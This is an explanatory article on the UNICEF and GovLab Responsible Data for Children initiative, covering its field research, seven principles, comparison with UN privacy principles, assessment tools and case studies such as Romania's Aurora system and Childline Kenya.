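# Responsible Data for Children: the UNICEF and GovLab initiative on handling children's data

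## Origins, partners and the field research behind the initiative

Responsible Data for Children (RD4C) is a joint initiative of UNICEF, the United Nations agency for children, and The GovLab, a research centre at New York University. The partners publish principles, practices and tools for organisations that handle data for and about children. These data describe children, individually or in groups, or inform decisions that affect them. Examples include a clinic's vaccination record and a count of the children in a district who live in institutions.

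UNICEF works in 190 countries and has gathered data on children for more than 70 years. Its country offices also help governments build systems that hold this data, including school registers, health databases and software for child-protection caseworkers. The GovLab (Governance Laboratory) studies how public institutions can use data and technology to govern better. The legal reference point for their joint work is the Convention on the Rights of the Child, which the UN General Assembly adopted in November 1989 and which more states have ratified than any other treaty. Under its four guiding principles, states may not discriminate between children and must put a child's best interests first, protect children's lives and development, and let children take part in decisions that affect them. The drafters finished before the web was in public use, so anyone applying the Convention to a biometric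 register or a messaging app has to work out what it requires.

In *Data Governance Fit for Children* (2022), UNICEF says it contributes field presence and leadership in data for children to RD4C, while The GovLab contributes knowledge of data governance. In the first phase, Robert MacTavish led the work at UNICEF, and a committee of UNICEF staff advised. Three GovLab researchers wrote the founding document, a synthesis report (Young, Campo and Verhulst, *Responsible Data for Children*, 2019). One of them, Stuart Campo, had earlier spent eight years at UNICEF. By March 2022, when The GovLab announced a training webinar, the team consisted of Stefaan Verhulst and Andrew Zahuranec from The GovLab and MacTavish and Eugenia Olliaro from UNICEF.

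### From a 2018 start to a UNICEF programme

UNICEF and the GovLab began work in December 2018. They wanted to learn through country visits what risks and opportunities data create in different programmes, and to produce free tools and principles for child-rights organisations. They also hoped to make data responsibility a habit from the planning stage onward, and to clarify how to uphold the Convention on the Rights of the Child in an age of mass data collection.

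The public launch must have been in November 2019, although The GovLab's *Launch* (2020), a notice about the toolkit, puts it in October. The GovLab (2019), writing two days after the event, describes a presentation and panel at UNICEF House on Tuesday 19 November, in the week of the Convention's thirtieth anniversary. The synthesis report, which the partners released at the launch, also has November on its cover, and its footnotes cite web pages accessed on 13 November. Case studies followed in March 2020 and the first tools in April.

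RD4C now belongs to a larger UNICEF programme, Data Governance Fit for Children (DG4C), which covers strengthening countries' data systems, work in fragile settings such as conflicts and disasters, and artificial intelligence. In November 2024, UNICEF and its partners made a public pledge named after the programme, the Commitment to Data Governance Fit for Children, at the UN World Data Forum in Medellín, Colombia. UNICEF (2024) lists The GovLab among the partners, along with the Early Childhood Authority of Abu Dhabi, the Datasphere Initiative, the Global Partnership for Sustainable Development Data, DevelopMetrics and Highway Child.

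PARIS21, an international partnership on development statistics, lists the pledge in its register as *Data Governance Fit for Children*. The pledge sets out a three-year project in which UNICEF's country offices are to pick a few contrasting settings and bring groups of young people together there. The young people help identify needs that data could meet and set terms for the use of their data. The team then turns the results into an open toolkit, takes it to governments and technology companies, and builds a prototype tool with one company. To measure success, the team plans to survey participants and track which recommendations governments and others write into their policies and systems.

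The first year produced mainly meetings. PARIS21's *Putting Children at the Center* reports a workshop in Florence in March 2025, youth-led sessions around the forum, a series of interviews and a declaration by children and young people on the handling of data. It mentions no government that has adopted a recommendation, though a three-year project could hardly have got that far in its first year. The next World Data Forum, due in Riyadh in November 2026, was the obvious occasion for a progress report, but on 23 October the organisers postponed it to 2027. *The UN World Data Forum Was Postponed* (SDGCounting and Kickert, 2026) counts more than 90 pledges from over 220 organisations in the same campaign as the Commitment.

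### Why treat children's data separately?

Most organisations already had some data protection policy by 2019, so the partners had to explain why children needed more. Young and colleagues observe that designers often build data systems with consenting adults in mind, and they give seven reasons why that fails children.

Children today leave a trail of data that often begins before birth, and the trail grows longer with each cohort. Nobody can predict how others will use this data decades later. Children usually do not decide whether to join the programmes that collect it. Many educated adults cannot understand privacy terms, and a child may have no way to judge the risk at all, so the authors conclude that children are owed a higher duty of care.

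Asking for consent does not solve this problem. The Red Cross, whose policy Young and colleagues cite, does not consider consent a valid legal basis for handling data in many emergencies, and it doubts that people consent freely when aid depends on a fingerprint. *Children and the Data Cycle* (2017), a paper by Berman and Albright for UNICEF, had raised a related problem. It argued that ethical standards for research with children had developed in offline settings and needed revision or additions for the online world, including an easy way for families to withdraw from continuous data collection.

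Group data describe a category of people, such as child-headed households, without identifying any individual, but they can still expose the whole group to harm. Planners want these data because they show where help is needed, but a map of households without adults would also help someone looking for unprotected children.

Two more reasons concern the services children receive. If an agency mishandles records, families may avoid vaccination, medicine or schooling, and the child then loses the service as well as privacy. Many children in the care of welfare organisations have also suffered violence or other trauma. Making them register repeatedly, or repeat confidential details to each new agency, can revive the experience and cause shame or guilt, which the authors call revictimisation. The last reasons are the growing volume of data, which people without training in child rights increasingly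 analyse, and biased algorithms.

Young and colleagues hold that these risks are distinct from those facing other vulnerable groups and the general public. Their list does not fully support this, because adult refugees also lose trust in agencies, repeat painful stories to officials and appear in sensitive group data. The real differences seem to be how long the data will follow a child and how little say the child has, and these make every other harm on the list worse. Judith Hanan, a technology manager at UNICEF, makes the same point about time in *Why children change the way we need to think about data* (2026), writing that children feel the consequences of data systems "first and longest". Young and colleagues give no figures for any of their seven reasons.

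### The data lifecycle and four kinds of infrastructure

To find where handling goes wrong, the team divided the life of a dataset into six stages:

- **Planning:** deciding what system to build, which data to collect and for what uses.
- **Collecting:** generating or extracting the data.
- **Storing and preparing:** holding the data and cleaning them for later work.
- **Sharing:** moving them between systems or organisations.
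- **Analysing:** interpreting them, by person or algorithm, to inform a decision.
- **Using:** taking the action that follows, if any, and eventually archiving or destroying the data.

Real projects do not always go through these stages in order, but the scheme still helps because a choice at one stage affects the rest. If the planners of a school register decide to record which pupils have lost their parents, everyone who later stores, shares or analyses the register takes on the risk that comes with that information.

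Responsible data handling at any stage depends on what Young and colleagues describe as four kinds of infrastructure. Institutional infrastructure is the structures and procedures within and between organisations. Technical infrastructure is systems and standards, human infrastructure is the skills and capacity of the people who do the work, and legal infrastructure is legislation and an organisation's own policies. The field visits revealed several cases where a country was strong in one kind and weak in another.

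### How the team did its research

The research took about a year. The team first reviewed policies and guidance, from rules on refugees' data to general manuals for humanitarian work. Most of these documents recognised that somebody must answer for harm done with data, but they differed widely on who that should be. The team then interviewed UNICEF staff and outside specialists. The questionnaire covered what data a programme collects, who signs off at each stage, what happens when people disagree, and how staff assess risk.

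The field research centred on visits to UNICEF's country offices in Romania, Kenya and Afghanistan. Romania is a middle-income country where UNICEF runs a relatively small programme. The Kenya office is large and well resourced, and handles both long-term development and humanitarian need. Afghanistan was an emergency setting. The team looked at personal, group and administrative data (the records that routine services generate). A sample agenda lists two days of interviews with staff in child protection, education, health, nutrition, sanitation and other areas, a day observing data work on site, a day-long workshop with UNICEF's government and charity partners, and a closing debrief.

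Young and colleagues concede that three countries "could never be fully representative" of the places where UNICEF works. Each visit lasted four to seven working days. UNICEF offices and their counterparts chose the observation sites, and the agenda excluded contact with children and caregivers. The authors do not state how many people they interviewed, so readers cannot tell how many people they mean when they write that "stakeholders" lacked clarity.

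Visits like these are a good way to find problems that insiders already know about. Staff have little reason to exaggerate failures in systems they run or pay for, so their admissions deserve some credence, and a problem found in three such different countries is unlikely to be purely local. But the visits cannot establish how common a problem is, and they could easily miss what UNICEF's partners did not see or did not want to show. They also leave out families, so the report's account of parents' trust comes from the people who provide the services.

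### What the team found in Romania, Kenya and Afghanistan

Staff and officials spoke most frankly about missed use, the failure to use data that exist, or could exist, and would help children. Unused records waste money and, worse, can still leak. Kenya's systems collected data well, but the team found little evidence that anyone consistently acted on the data. Nobody had released a public report on educational outcomes from the national education database in two years, and UNICEF staff and their counterparts across sectors acknowledged that much of their data went underused. In Afghanistan, UNICEF and government officials called missed use a major barrier to helping children. They lacked skilled staff and a clear idea of what the data were for, and insecurity kept some systems from operating in whole regions.

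The obstacle in Romania was that ministries held overlapping records, especially in health and child protection, and officials were often unsure which database was authoritative. Data handlers in all three countries wanted systems that could exchange records, which would reduce duplication and spare children from telling the same story to several agencies. Exchanging records would also make it easier for people who should not see sensitive records to access them, and in many places those who wanted these systems could not say what technical and legal safeguards were required.

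Much of this involved unclear decision-making. In Kenya, neither the national ministries nor the county authorities had well-defined procedures for deciding whether, when and how to collect or share records such as a child's school enrolment or use of social services. Romanian institutions did not always document such decisions. Young and colleagues call the missing record "decision provenance", meaning an account of who decided what about data at each stage of its lifecycle, and why. Without it, an organisation cannot easily trace a problem to the decision that caused it. In Kenya, UNICEF and its partners regularly took research projects to ethics boards before collecting data, but they had not extended that practice to the administrative systems that record children's details every day.

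Officials in Romania widely believed that complying with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law, was enough. The researchers call this belief "understandable but risky". GDPR protects personal data, so it may not cover a table of households by type of vulnerability, even if the table would help someone target those households. Separate datasets that look harmless can also reveal something sensitive when combined, which specialists call the mosaic effect. Romanian institutions had no procedure for cases that the regulation did not clearly address. In Afghanistan, GDPR did not bind UNICEF's office, but the researchers warn that European charities unsure of the law's reach might refuse to share data that children's services needed. They give no example of this happening.

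The research team's broadest finding was what it called a paradox, reported in all three countries. Most of the expertise in responsible data handling was at national level, where officials mostly see aggregated and less sensitive figures. Local institutions and frontline workers held the names, case histories and health details. They knew their own fields but often had little training in data protection. In Kenya, people below the national level prepared and aggregated large amounts of personal data before it reached any ministry. UNICEF staff and partners in Afghanistan said that notions of privacy had never really existed in the country's culture, which made the subject hard to explain in villages. That sweeping claim deserves caution because the team did not interview members of those communities.

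Some workers with little training still handled data carefully. Frontline workers in Romania protected children's information because families would otherwise stop letting them in, even if they never thought of this as data protection. Across the three countries, the team found that good handling often depended on capable individuals and not on written policy. Young and colleagues recommended that organisations document these habits and make them standard, and they ended their report with seven principles to guide that work.

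## The seven principles and what they require

Young and colleagues attached practical steps to each of the seven principles, 18 steps in all. The principles are voluntary. UNICEF's *Behind the scenes of Responsible Data for Children* (2022) describes them as a "North Star" for the initiative's work. The 2019 report sets no penalty for ignoring them and does not define a breach, but the wording usually makes clear what would count as one.

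### What each principle asks of an organisation

**Purpose-Driven.** Before collecting data, an organisation has to state why it needs the data and how the data will improve children's lives. If it cannot name a benefit for children, it should not collect, store, share or analyse the data. It should work out who needs which information at each stage, set goals and measures of success, and review existing datasets so that it does not overlook data it could use. A charity would breach this principle if it added questions about income to a registration form because the answers might be useful one day.

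**People-Centric.** The effects on children and their caregivers come before efficiency. The two practices are assessing the risks of group data and scrutinising inferred data, meaning conclusions about a child drawn from other information. A ministry would breach this principle if it published a map of child-headed households without asking who else might use it.

**Participatory.** Organisations should inform and involve children, caregivers and communities, especially marginalised ones. After delivering a service, they should go back to ask whether it worked, and they should study local risks with people who know the place. Young and colleagues also want "contextual consent", a process that suits the setting and involves more than clicking a box. It can include families in designing and reviewing the project. An agency does not meet this principle if it collects signatures at registration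 and never speaks to the families again.

**Protective of Children's Rights.** This principle is based on children's distinct needs and the fact that other people make important decisions for them. Its only practice is to classify information by risk and sensitivity, so that protection stays consistent across regions and staff changes. Biometric data, health data, data from conflict areas, and datasets with errors or biases all rank high. Protecting a list of abuse survivors no more than a list of school supplies would violate the principle. Classification is useful, but it is mostly a security measure and seems insufficient to put a principle about children's rights into practice.

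Under the **proportional** principle, an organisation should collect and keep only the data its purpose requires. It should set retention periods, check that any re-use is legitimate, destroy outdated data and shut down old systems securely. An aid agency would breach this principle if it still held children's fingerprints years after a food programme closed and had no reason to keep them.

The **Professionally Accountable** principle requires organisations to record decision provenance, write good habits into common standards, appoint data stewards and limit access to staff who need it. A data steward is a person or team with a mandate to oversee responsible data handling across the organisation. Young and colleagues argue that staff will not take up high-level principles unless somebody has the job of acting on them. An organisation does not meet this principle if nobody can name the person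 who approved a transfer of case files.

**Prevention of Harms across the Data Life Cycle.** Staff should look for risks at every stage, not just collection. They should review laws and earlier projects, assess local risks and plan for transitions, such as a new computer system or a change of mandate. An agency would breach the principle if it handed a child-protection database to a ministry without agreeing who would control access.

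The principles overlap a good deal. Young and colleagues list assessing local risks under both Participatory and Prevention of Harms, and the forgotten fingerprints would breach at least two principles. The overlap does little harm when the principles are used to plan a project, but it would make a score or an audit based on them hard to interpret.

### What changed from the UN's privacy principles

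The starting point was the UN System Chief Executives Board's *Principles on Personal Data Protection and Privacy*, a set of ten principles for UN organisations. A UN management committee adopted them on 11 October 2018, according to the UN System Chief Executives Board, about two months before RD4C began. Young and colleagues match the two sets as follows:

| UN principle | RD4C principles matched to it |
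| --- | --- |
| Fair and Legitimate Processing | Participatory; People-Centric; Purpose-Driven |
| Purpose Specification | Purpose-Driven |
| Proportionality and Necessity | Proportional |
| Retention | Proportional |
| Accuracy | Prevention of Harms |
| Confidentiality | Protective of Children's Rights; Prevention of Harms |
| Security | Protective of Children's Rights; Prevention of Harms |
| Transparency | Protective of Children's Rights; Professionally Accountable |
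| Transfers | Prevention of Harms |
| Accountability | Professionally Accountable |

All ten UN principles appear in the table, but some of the matches are loose. Fair and Legitimate Processing lists the grounds on which a UN body may handle personal data. It does not require consultation, so the Participatory principle is largely new. The UN text mentions children only once, as an example of vulnerable people whose data call for caution.

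RD4C also leaves out some of the UN text. Under the UN's transparency principle, organisations should tell people, where possible, how to ask to see, correct or delete their data. None of the 18 RD4C practices covers such requests, which is an odd omission given that children's records may follow them for life.

RD4C's additions are more substantial. The UN principles mainly restrict what an organisation may do with data, and they don't oblige it to use data it already holds. RD4C also treats it as a failure when an organisation misses a chance to use data. It makes group data a routine concern, whereas the UN principles cover personal data and are offered only as a possible benchmark for other data in sensitive settings.

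Andrew Young, the lead author of the 2019 report, made the case for this in a brief for UNICEF (2020). In 2007 a campaign called Eyes on Darfur collected satellite images of Sudanese villages to help the humanitarian response to the war. The data it released named no individuals, yet a later analysis found that militants were more likely to attack the monitored villages. Campaigners may have chosen villages that were already in danger, so this does not prove that the images caused attacks, but it shows how data that names no one could still put a community at risk. Young also shows how the risk grows as an analysis narrows from all two-person households in a village to those with a child, and then to those headed by a child.

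Consent offers little protection, because a family that refuses to take part still belongs to the group the table describes. Redress is also difficult, because the law grants it almost entirely to individuals and it is often unclear who may speak for a group. Young suggests panels of residents, caregivers and children to deliberate on such data. He also wants organisations to justify creating any new category of children, and to stop using group data if they cannot assess the risk. He concedes that people looking for "rigorous, field-tested methodologies" in this area will be disappointed.

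General humanitarian guidance now addresses the same issues. The Data Responsibility Working Group's *Data Responsibility in Humanitarian Action* (2023) applies to personal and non-personal data, including data that identify groups. This overlap is not entirely independent support for RD4C, because Stuart Campo, who co-wrote the 2019 report, was one of the working group's four co-chairs.

### Consent, missed use and re-use

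The People-Centric principle does not always require consent. Data work should meet "some combination" of four conditions: children or caregivers have consented to it, they clearly understand it, it demonstrably serves children's interests, and a law or institutional mandate requires it. Young and colleagues join these with "and/or", so one might be enough. An institution could then cite a mandate it had written itself.

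The UN principles are just as flexible, accepting any one of consent, the person's best interests, the organisation's mandate or another legal basis that the organisation identifies. The Red Cross's doubts about consent in emergencies are a good reason for this flexibility. The Purpose-Driven principle also limits it by ruling out any data use without a clear benefit to children, whatever the mandate. But stating a benefit is easier than demonstrating one. Organisations would do better to require a demonstrable benefit and to explain the work to families whenever they can, even when they do not need permission.

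Young and colleagues also do not say who decides when a child and a parent disagree. They refer to the consent of "children and/or their guardians", which could give a sixteen-year-old a veto or no say.

The duty to avoid missed use can conflict with proportionality. Missed use includes data that could exist but do not, so a conscientious manager might take the duty as a reason to collect more, while proportionality is a reason to collect less and delete sooner. The practices partly address this conflict. Staff should ask what would happen if they did not collect or use the information, but go ahead only where the use is appropriate and legitimate. On this reading, staff have a duty to look for helpful uses and should judge by the other principles which of them are acceptable.

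That works better for collection than for deletion, which cannot be undone. *Basic Principles of Data Protection*, a chapter in a handbook for humanitarian organisations, points out that aid agencies may hold the only records from an emergency. Victims or their descendants may need them years later to prove identity or legal status, or to claim reparations. A child who lost her family in a war could need such records. Young and colleagues allow archiving as well as destruction, but the retention period should depend on how long the child may need the record, which can be far longer than the programme lasts.

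The rule on re-use is the strictest. Using data for a new purpose requires an appropriate legal basis, and the new use must be consistent with both the original intent and the consent people first gave. If not, "re-use should not occur." The UN principles forbid only uses that are incompatible with the original purpose and have no separate condition about earlier consent.

RD4C therefore lets an organisation collect data without consent but requires consent to use them again. It is unclear how this applies to records that an organisation collected under a legal mandate, without anyone's consent. Read literally, the rule could block all re-use of such records, including much of the administrative data that Young and colleagues want organisations to use more. They also observe that many of the uses that benefit children are secondary. The workable reading is that any limits families set on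 their consent remain binding, and that where there was no consent, the legal basis and original purpose determine whether the records can be re-used.

### An illustration: attendance records for child protection

In a hypothetical case, a district child-protection office suspects that some pupils who stop attending school have left to marry or work. It asks the education office for the attendance register, with names, ages, addresses and absences. Parents supplied the names, ages and addresses at enrolment so that the school could teach their children and monitor attendance.

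The education office should first ask what will happen to the children on the list. If there are no social workers to visit them, sharing their names puts them at risk without helping them, and the office should refuse the request. If help is available, the child-protection office needs only the names of pupils with long unexplained absences, not their marks or health notes. Even a table without names needs care, because a count of absent girls by village could interest traffickers.

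The re-use rule is the hardest to apply. Child-protection law may provide a legal basis, but it is debatable whether the request fits the original intent. Schools take attendance partly to keep children in school, yet few parents would expect the register to reach a social worker. If the enrolment form limited the data to school use, the request does not meet the consent condition. However, refusing might leave a child in danger when the office already has information that could reveal the danger, which would be a clear case of missed use.

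Much of the work can go ahead anyway. The education office can supply counts by school, leaving out very small numbers, so that the child-protection office knows where to send staff. Teachers can contact the families of absent pupils and offer a referral. Next year's enrolment form can explain the new use of the data. A data steward should record the decision, restrict access and set a deletion date.

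None of this helps a girl whose parents are arranging her marriage, because contacting them might speed up the marriage. The RD4C re-use rule has no exception for a child in immediate danger. A UN agency in the same position could cite her best interests under the UN principles, provided the new use was compatible with the original purpose. If the law allows it, the education office should share her record and write down why. The Convention's best-interests principle supports that choice better than the re-use rule does.

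### Guidance for practitioners and rules for governments

RD4C is meant mainly for people who run programmes. Separate work at UNICEF focuses on governments, regulators and companies. That work began in May 2021 with a manifesto, *The Case for Better Governance of Children’s Data*, which drew on a working group of 17 experts. UNICEF Innocenti, the agency's research office, continues the work.

The manifesto's ten actions include moving responsibility for data protection from children to companies and governments, and protecting everyone under 18 regardless of the age of consent. UNICEF also wants regulators to be funded and children's interests to be represented in courts and complaints procedures. By the end of 2020, about 128 countries and territories had data protection laws, but UNICEF found that very few protected children adequately.

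In *Reimagining data governance for children*, Penagos and Day (2025) describe six tools for putting such laws into effect. Some regulators have issued children's codes, which can ban commercial profiling and require high privacy settings by default. Some countries require companies to assess the risks to children before launching a product. Regulators can also test new technology with companies in a supervised trial, or "sandbox". The other tools are certification, industry standards and software that checks compliance.

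The two approaches address different problems. A children's code with penalties might stop a games company from selling children's locations, while a voluntary principle is unlikely to, because the company profits from the sale. But a nurse or caseworker in a country with no working regulator needs guidance now, and data protection law often doesn't cover the group data she handles. UNICEF treats the approaches as complementary. The manifesto refers readers to the RD4C principles, and UNICEF's *Good governance of children's data* lists Stefaan Verhulst of The GovLab and Eugenia Olliaro of UNICEF, both from the RD4C team, among the later project's advisers.

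Regulations are also not always carried out as written. Penagos and Day open with a 13-year-old whose country has strong laws but weak implementation, so a game on her mother's phone still collects and sells her details. *Who controls children’s education data* (2022) found that in the United Kingdom, the data the government requires from schools were effectively governed, with some problematic exceptions, but enforcement was looser for commercial providers of classroom technology.

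### Can voluntary principles hold anyone to account?

Published criticism of the RD4C principles themselves is hard to find, but critics have objected to self-regulation in humanitarian work generally. Gargi Sharma, in *What Real Accountability in the Humanitarian Sector Can Look Like*, argues that agencies answer mainly to donors and member states rather than to the people they serve. They are often not required to tell those people about a data breach. Some organisations have legal immunity, so victims cannot sue them unless they waive it, which they very rarely do. Even without immunity, a powerful agency may face no serious challenge where courts are weak.

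This applies to RD4C, whose practices make staff accountable to their own organisation through records, stewards and standards. None of them gives a child or parent a way to complain, or requires an organisation to notify families after a breach. Sharma proposes anonymous complaints procedures, published privacy assessments, breach response plans, and an independent body to investigate breaches. RD4C could adopt the first three without a change in the law. Donors could also push agencies towards certification with outside review.

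The Data Responsibility Working Group reports that practitioners used the first edition of its guidance in at least twenty humanitarian responses within two years. This gives some support to defenders of voluntary guidance, but the count is the group's own and does not show that anyone was safer as a result. In the same document, the group describes practice as "often inconsistent" and lists a lack of accountability mechanisms among the sector's problems.

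Voluntary standards can become binding through contracts. Young and colleagues recommended this route in 2019, suggesting standard language on children's data in partnership and supply agreements. UNICEF's personal data policy turns the UN principles into a compliance framework for its offices and those who process data on its behalf. In one agreement for sharing datasets, UNICEF requires the partner to confirm that it has a data protection policy consistent with UNICEF's own. But the clause refers to the personal data policy and not to RD4C, so a partner could comply with it and still ignore group data, participation and missed use.

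## The tools and case studies in practice

Nobody enforces the RD4C principles, so they have an effect only if people apply them. RD4C offers five tools for doing so, all but one made by the partners. The GovLab launched the toolkit with four tools in April 2020, and the partners later added a 22-question audit.

### Four tools for taking stock

The Data Ecosystem Mapping Tool has the broadest scope. In 2019, UNICEF's office in Afghanistan was already listing every data system it used or supported, and Romania and Kenya had started technical audits of theirs. Young and colleagues proposed a common method for this work, in which UNICEF, government and charity staff would fill in the map together at a workshop. They would list the systems that record children's details as they use different services, and note how sensitive each system's data are, who can see them and what technology the system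 runs on. The finished inventory shows duplicate systems, gaps and data that could be put to better use. *Ecosystem Mapping for Children's Data* explains that people often have to make decisions without a detailed picture of the current situation. Romania's ministries, which had overlapping health and child-protection records, faced this problem.

Decision Provenance Mapping is for people who are designing or assessing an investment in data. They list the main decision points, which can fall at any stage of the data lifecycle, and note who influences each one, inside and outside the organisation. The map shows where nobody clearly owns a decision, so the team can assign it to someone.

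The Opportunity and Risk Diagnostic takes an organisation through the seven principles with broad questions about a project or system. It ends with a list of areas that need attention and the next steps. The 22 Questions audit does a similar job faster, for the people who run a system. The Living Library, an online collection on innovation in governance, carries the launch announcement, which sorts the questions into five groups:

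- **Why** the system exists.
- **What** data it handles.
- **Who** is involved, including the people the data describe.
- **How** policies and procedures govern it.
- **When and where** it operates.

Both tools compare one system with the same seven principles, so a small charity could probably choose either and skip the other.

### The Ethical Assessment

The most detailed tool comes from another organisation. The Data for Children Collaborative is a partnership of UNICEF, the Scottish Government and the University of Edinburgh that runs data-science projects for children. It developed the Ethical Assessment with a company called Ethical Intelligence Associates, according to the Data for Children Collaborative's *Our Ethical Assessment is Now Live!*

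The central tool is a questionnaire called the Road Map, which the project team fills in. It has 25 questions for the start of a project, eight to revisit along the way and six to answer before publication. The team first states its goal and how children will benefit, then lists everyone the project could affect and the good and bad effects on each. Teams are told in a note not to promise policy changes unless the government concerned has agreed to them.

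The questions about data are the most demanding. One is "Is it necessary for your project to be able to identify individuals?" Others require the team to justify every variable it requests. The team must also check that its plans match the purpose people consented to, which applies the RD4C rule on re-use. Finally, it must consider whether merging datasets could identify someone, and the implications of using data science to make predictions about children.

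During the project, the team answers questions about whether the expected benefit has changed, who has gained access to the data and who no longer needs that access. If the team adds a data source, it has to answer the data questions again. Before publication, it considers how the findings might harm children.

A companion guide, the Highway Code, gives definitions and example answers, and every team takes safeguarding training. The Data for Children Collaborative's *Ethics* describes a review of the answers after each phase. Once the team has completed the first assessment and the training, the Collaborative signs off a "Driving Licence" and the project can begin. As The GovLab describes them, the other four tools do not require an organisation to act on what it finds.

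That sign-off makes the Ethical Assessment the strongest of the five, but it has weaknesses. The Collaborative reviews projects from its own portfolio, which it presumably wants to succeed. The Road Map has no direct question about whether children or parents helped design the project. Teams only have to list the stakeholders and their "level of engagement" with each. The last two phases end with a question about whether the team can "confidently answer" that it still meets each principle, and few teams will say no.

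### Aurora: from a UNICEF pilot to a state system

The partners also published case studies of systems that the research team had seen in 2019. Young presents them in *The Responsible Data for Children (RD4C) Case Studies* as a source of lessons about good practice and barriers. UNICEF built, runs or supports all the systems discussed below, so it was partly assessing its own work.

Aurora, in Romania, holds detailed information about identifiable families. Community workers visit households with a mobile app and record every member. Their method measures 17 vulnerabilities and 37 sub-vulnerabilities, and the app works out which apply to the women and children in the home and suggests a basic package of services. A web platform combines the results for local, county and national authorities. At the end of 2023, according to UNICEF's *Aurora*, the system covered 172,352 people in 57,568 households,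 including 29,800 children. It classed about 93% of them all as vulnerable. A high share is to be expected because UNICEF had sent workers to some of the country's poorest places, but the label doesn't help workers much in deciding whom to visit first when it applies to nearly everyone.

In *Tutorials on Responsible Data for Children (RD4C)*, Marine Ragnet of The GovLab presents Aurora as people-centric because its designers considered caregivers' needs as well as children's. UNICEF adds that the system protects personal data but doesn't explain how. However, because Aurora records the whole household, it gathers a lot of data about adults and siblings, and each diagnosis is inferred data that could stay with a family for years. The method calls for a new assessment every nine months, which gives a family a chance to lose an outdated label if someone returns to reassess them.

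UNICEF always planned to hand Aurora over to the government. In 2020 a law extended the package of services to the whole country, and in 2021 UNICEF signed a handover agreement with the national authority for children's rights and adoption. The state's new information system, SINA, was still in development in 2022, and UNICEF's own projects in Bacău and Brașov counties kept using Aurora. A 2023 law on preventing the separation of children from their families then made Aurora the prevention component of SINA, completing the handover, at least in law. UNICEF's chronology ends there and does not show how well the state has run the system since.

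### Mapping the decisions behind Aurora

UNICEF's account names enough of the people involved to sketch how Decision Provenance Mapping would work on Aurora. The last column of this illustration lists what a team would still need to find out.

| Stage | Decision | Who makes or influences it | Questions to settle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Planning | Which vulnerabilities to measure | UNICEF's project team; the government, which adopted the method nationally | Why is each item necessary, and who can remove one? |
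| Collecting | What to record about a household | Community workers; county coordinators | Can a family refuse and still receive services? |
| Storing and preparing | Where to keep records, and for how long | ATTA Systems, which helped build the software; the national authority | Who deletes a record, and when? |
| Sharing | Who sees names and who sees totals | County offices for child protection, health and education; central institutions; UNICEF | Did UNICEF keep its access after the handover? |
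| Analysing | Which answers count as a vulnerability | The designers of the method and the software | Can a community worker overrule the app? |
| Using | Which services a family gets | Community workers; local authorities | Who answers to the family if a service is unavailable? |

A team would ask the people in the third column these questions and write down the answers. If two offices each believe the other is responsible, or nobody can answer, the team has found a gap.

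The handover makes the exercise more urgent. Families first gave their details to community workers in a UNICEF project. A mother who described her problems to get help might be alarmed to find the record in SINA, whose full name refers to adoption. The 2023 law aims to keep children with their families, which is close to Aurora's original purpose, so the transfer probably meets the purpose condition of the RD4C re-use rule. Whether it meets the consent condition depends on what workers told families at the time, which a decision map drawn up before 2021 could have recorded.

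### Childline Kenya: the log that missed readers

Childline Kenya is a helpline for children who suffer violence or neglect. It records calls and keeps case records for the children it helps. In October 2021, *Call for Help* (Foley, 2021) reported that weekly calls had more than doubled since Kenya confirmed its first COVID-19 case. The State Department for Children Services' *Child HelpLine* describes the service, reached by calling 116, as a partnership between the government and Childline.

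Ragnet reports two safeguards. First, at the start of each call, the counsellor explains that Childline is recording the conversation and promises that only case-management staff will have access to it, unless a service provider needs the information for an authorised referral. Second, only approved staff have the credentials to open, change or print certain records.

The gap was in the audit trail, the automatic log of what users do. It recorded when someone edited, deleted or printed a record, but not when someone only opened it. A helpline counsellor with valid credentials could look up a neighbour's child, read about the abuse and close the file without leaving a trace. If the story then spread, a manager could find out who had printed the record, but not who had read it or photographed the screen. The log therefore protected the accuracy of the records much better than their confidentiality.

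The software should log each time someone views a case, and a supervisor should regularly check the log for staff who open cases they are not working on. This makes the log longer and gives the supervisor more work, but without the checks the extra entries would help only after a leak.

Children can now also contact the helpline on WhatsApp. Those who write in won't hear a notice that a counsellor reads out at the start of a call, so Childline also needs a short written version.

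### Afghanistan's nutrition database after August 2021

The Nutrition Online Database poses less risk to individual children because it gives its users aggregated figures, which planners use to decide where to deliver services. These figures can still expose a group, particularly in a small district. Ragnet presents the database as an example of professional accountability, since users received training and administrators received manuals on preventing unauthorised access. Both measures are sensible, although the manuals only help if administrators follow them.

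The database seems to have survived the Taliban's takeover in August 2021. Wahdati and Prendiville (2024), in *Review of existing nutrition-relevant information in Afghanistan*, describe an online nutrition database that the health ministry hosted and UNICEF supported in May 2024. They don't mention RD4C, but the name, the host and UNICEF's role suggest this is the same system. Clinics run by charities send it figures on malnutrition treatment, infant feeding, supplements and supplies, and aid agencies use the results to plan their response.

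The review drew on discussions with more than 20 people, including staff of the ministry's nutrition directorate. Over 90% of health facilities reported every month, but about 9.5 million people, a quarter of the population, lived in areas without a fixed health facility, and the data did not regularly include them. The figures were therefore most likely to miss the very children at greatest risk of going without treatment. Staff at many facilities lacked the capacity to record data accurately, though the nutrition database had more people and money for quality control than the ministry's general health database.

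Missed use of data, already a problem in 2019, also continued. The group coordinating food aid did not routinely use the clinics' nutrition figures in its analysis, and the group coordinating nutrition aid produced no regular written analysis. Wahdati and Prendiville examined quality, relevance and use but not privacy, so it remains unclear whether the access controls that RD4C praised outlasted the change of government.

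### InForm and the household surveys

InForm is one of two other systems that RD4C's training uses as examples. It is a data collection tool that brings records from several agencies into one secure platform, where staff can analyse them and display the results. Its designers worked from users' needs. Keeping the records together means a single breach could expose more of them, so access rules matter more than they did when each agency kept its own files.

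The Multiple Indicator Cluster Surveys (MICS) are household surveys that UNICEF uses to track the condition of children around the world. The data that interviewers collect go through strict checks in the field, including comparisons between answers within an interview. The survey team told RD4C that security was paramount. Ragnet does not identify a gap in either system.

Some of these examples fit their principles poorly. Ragnet uses InForm to illustrate the Participatory principle because agencies have to work together to use it, but that principle is about involving children, caregivers and communities. She uses Childline's opening notice to illustrate proportionality, although the notice doesn't limit how much data the helpline collects or how long it keeps that data. Trainees could conclude that these principles require less than they do.

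### Reach, training and the Primero service

According to The Living Library's *A Global Relaunch of RD4C.org to Better Advance Responsible Data*, the initiative's website has reached more than 10,000 users in 165 countries since 2019, and they have viewed its tools and resources over 74,000 times. The relaunched site is available in English, Spanish, French, Arabic and Chinese. Because the relaunch came after the November 2024 pledge, the total covers at least five years, or about 2,000 users a year, with about seven views per user. That is a respectable audience for a specialist subject, but the figures don't measure how many organisations completed a tool, since a view could be a student skimming a page or a ministry downloading an audit.

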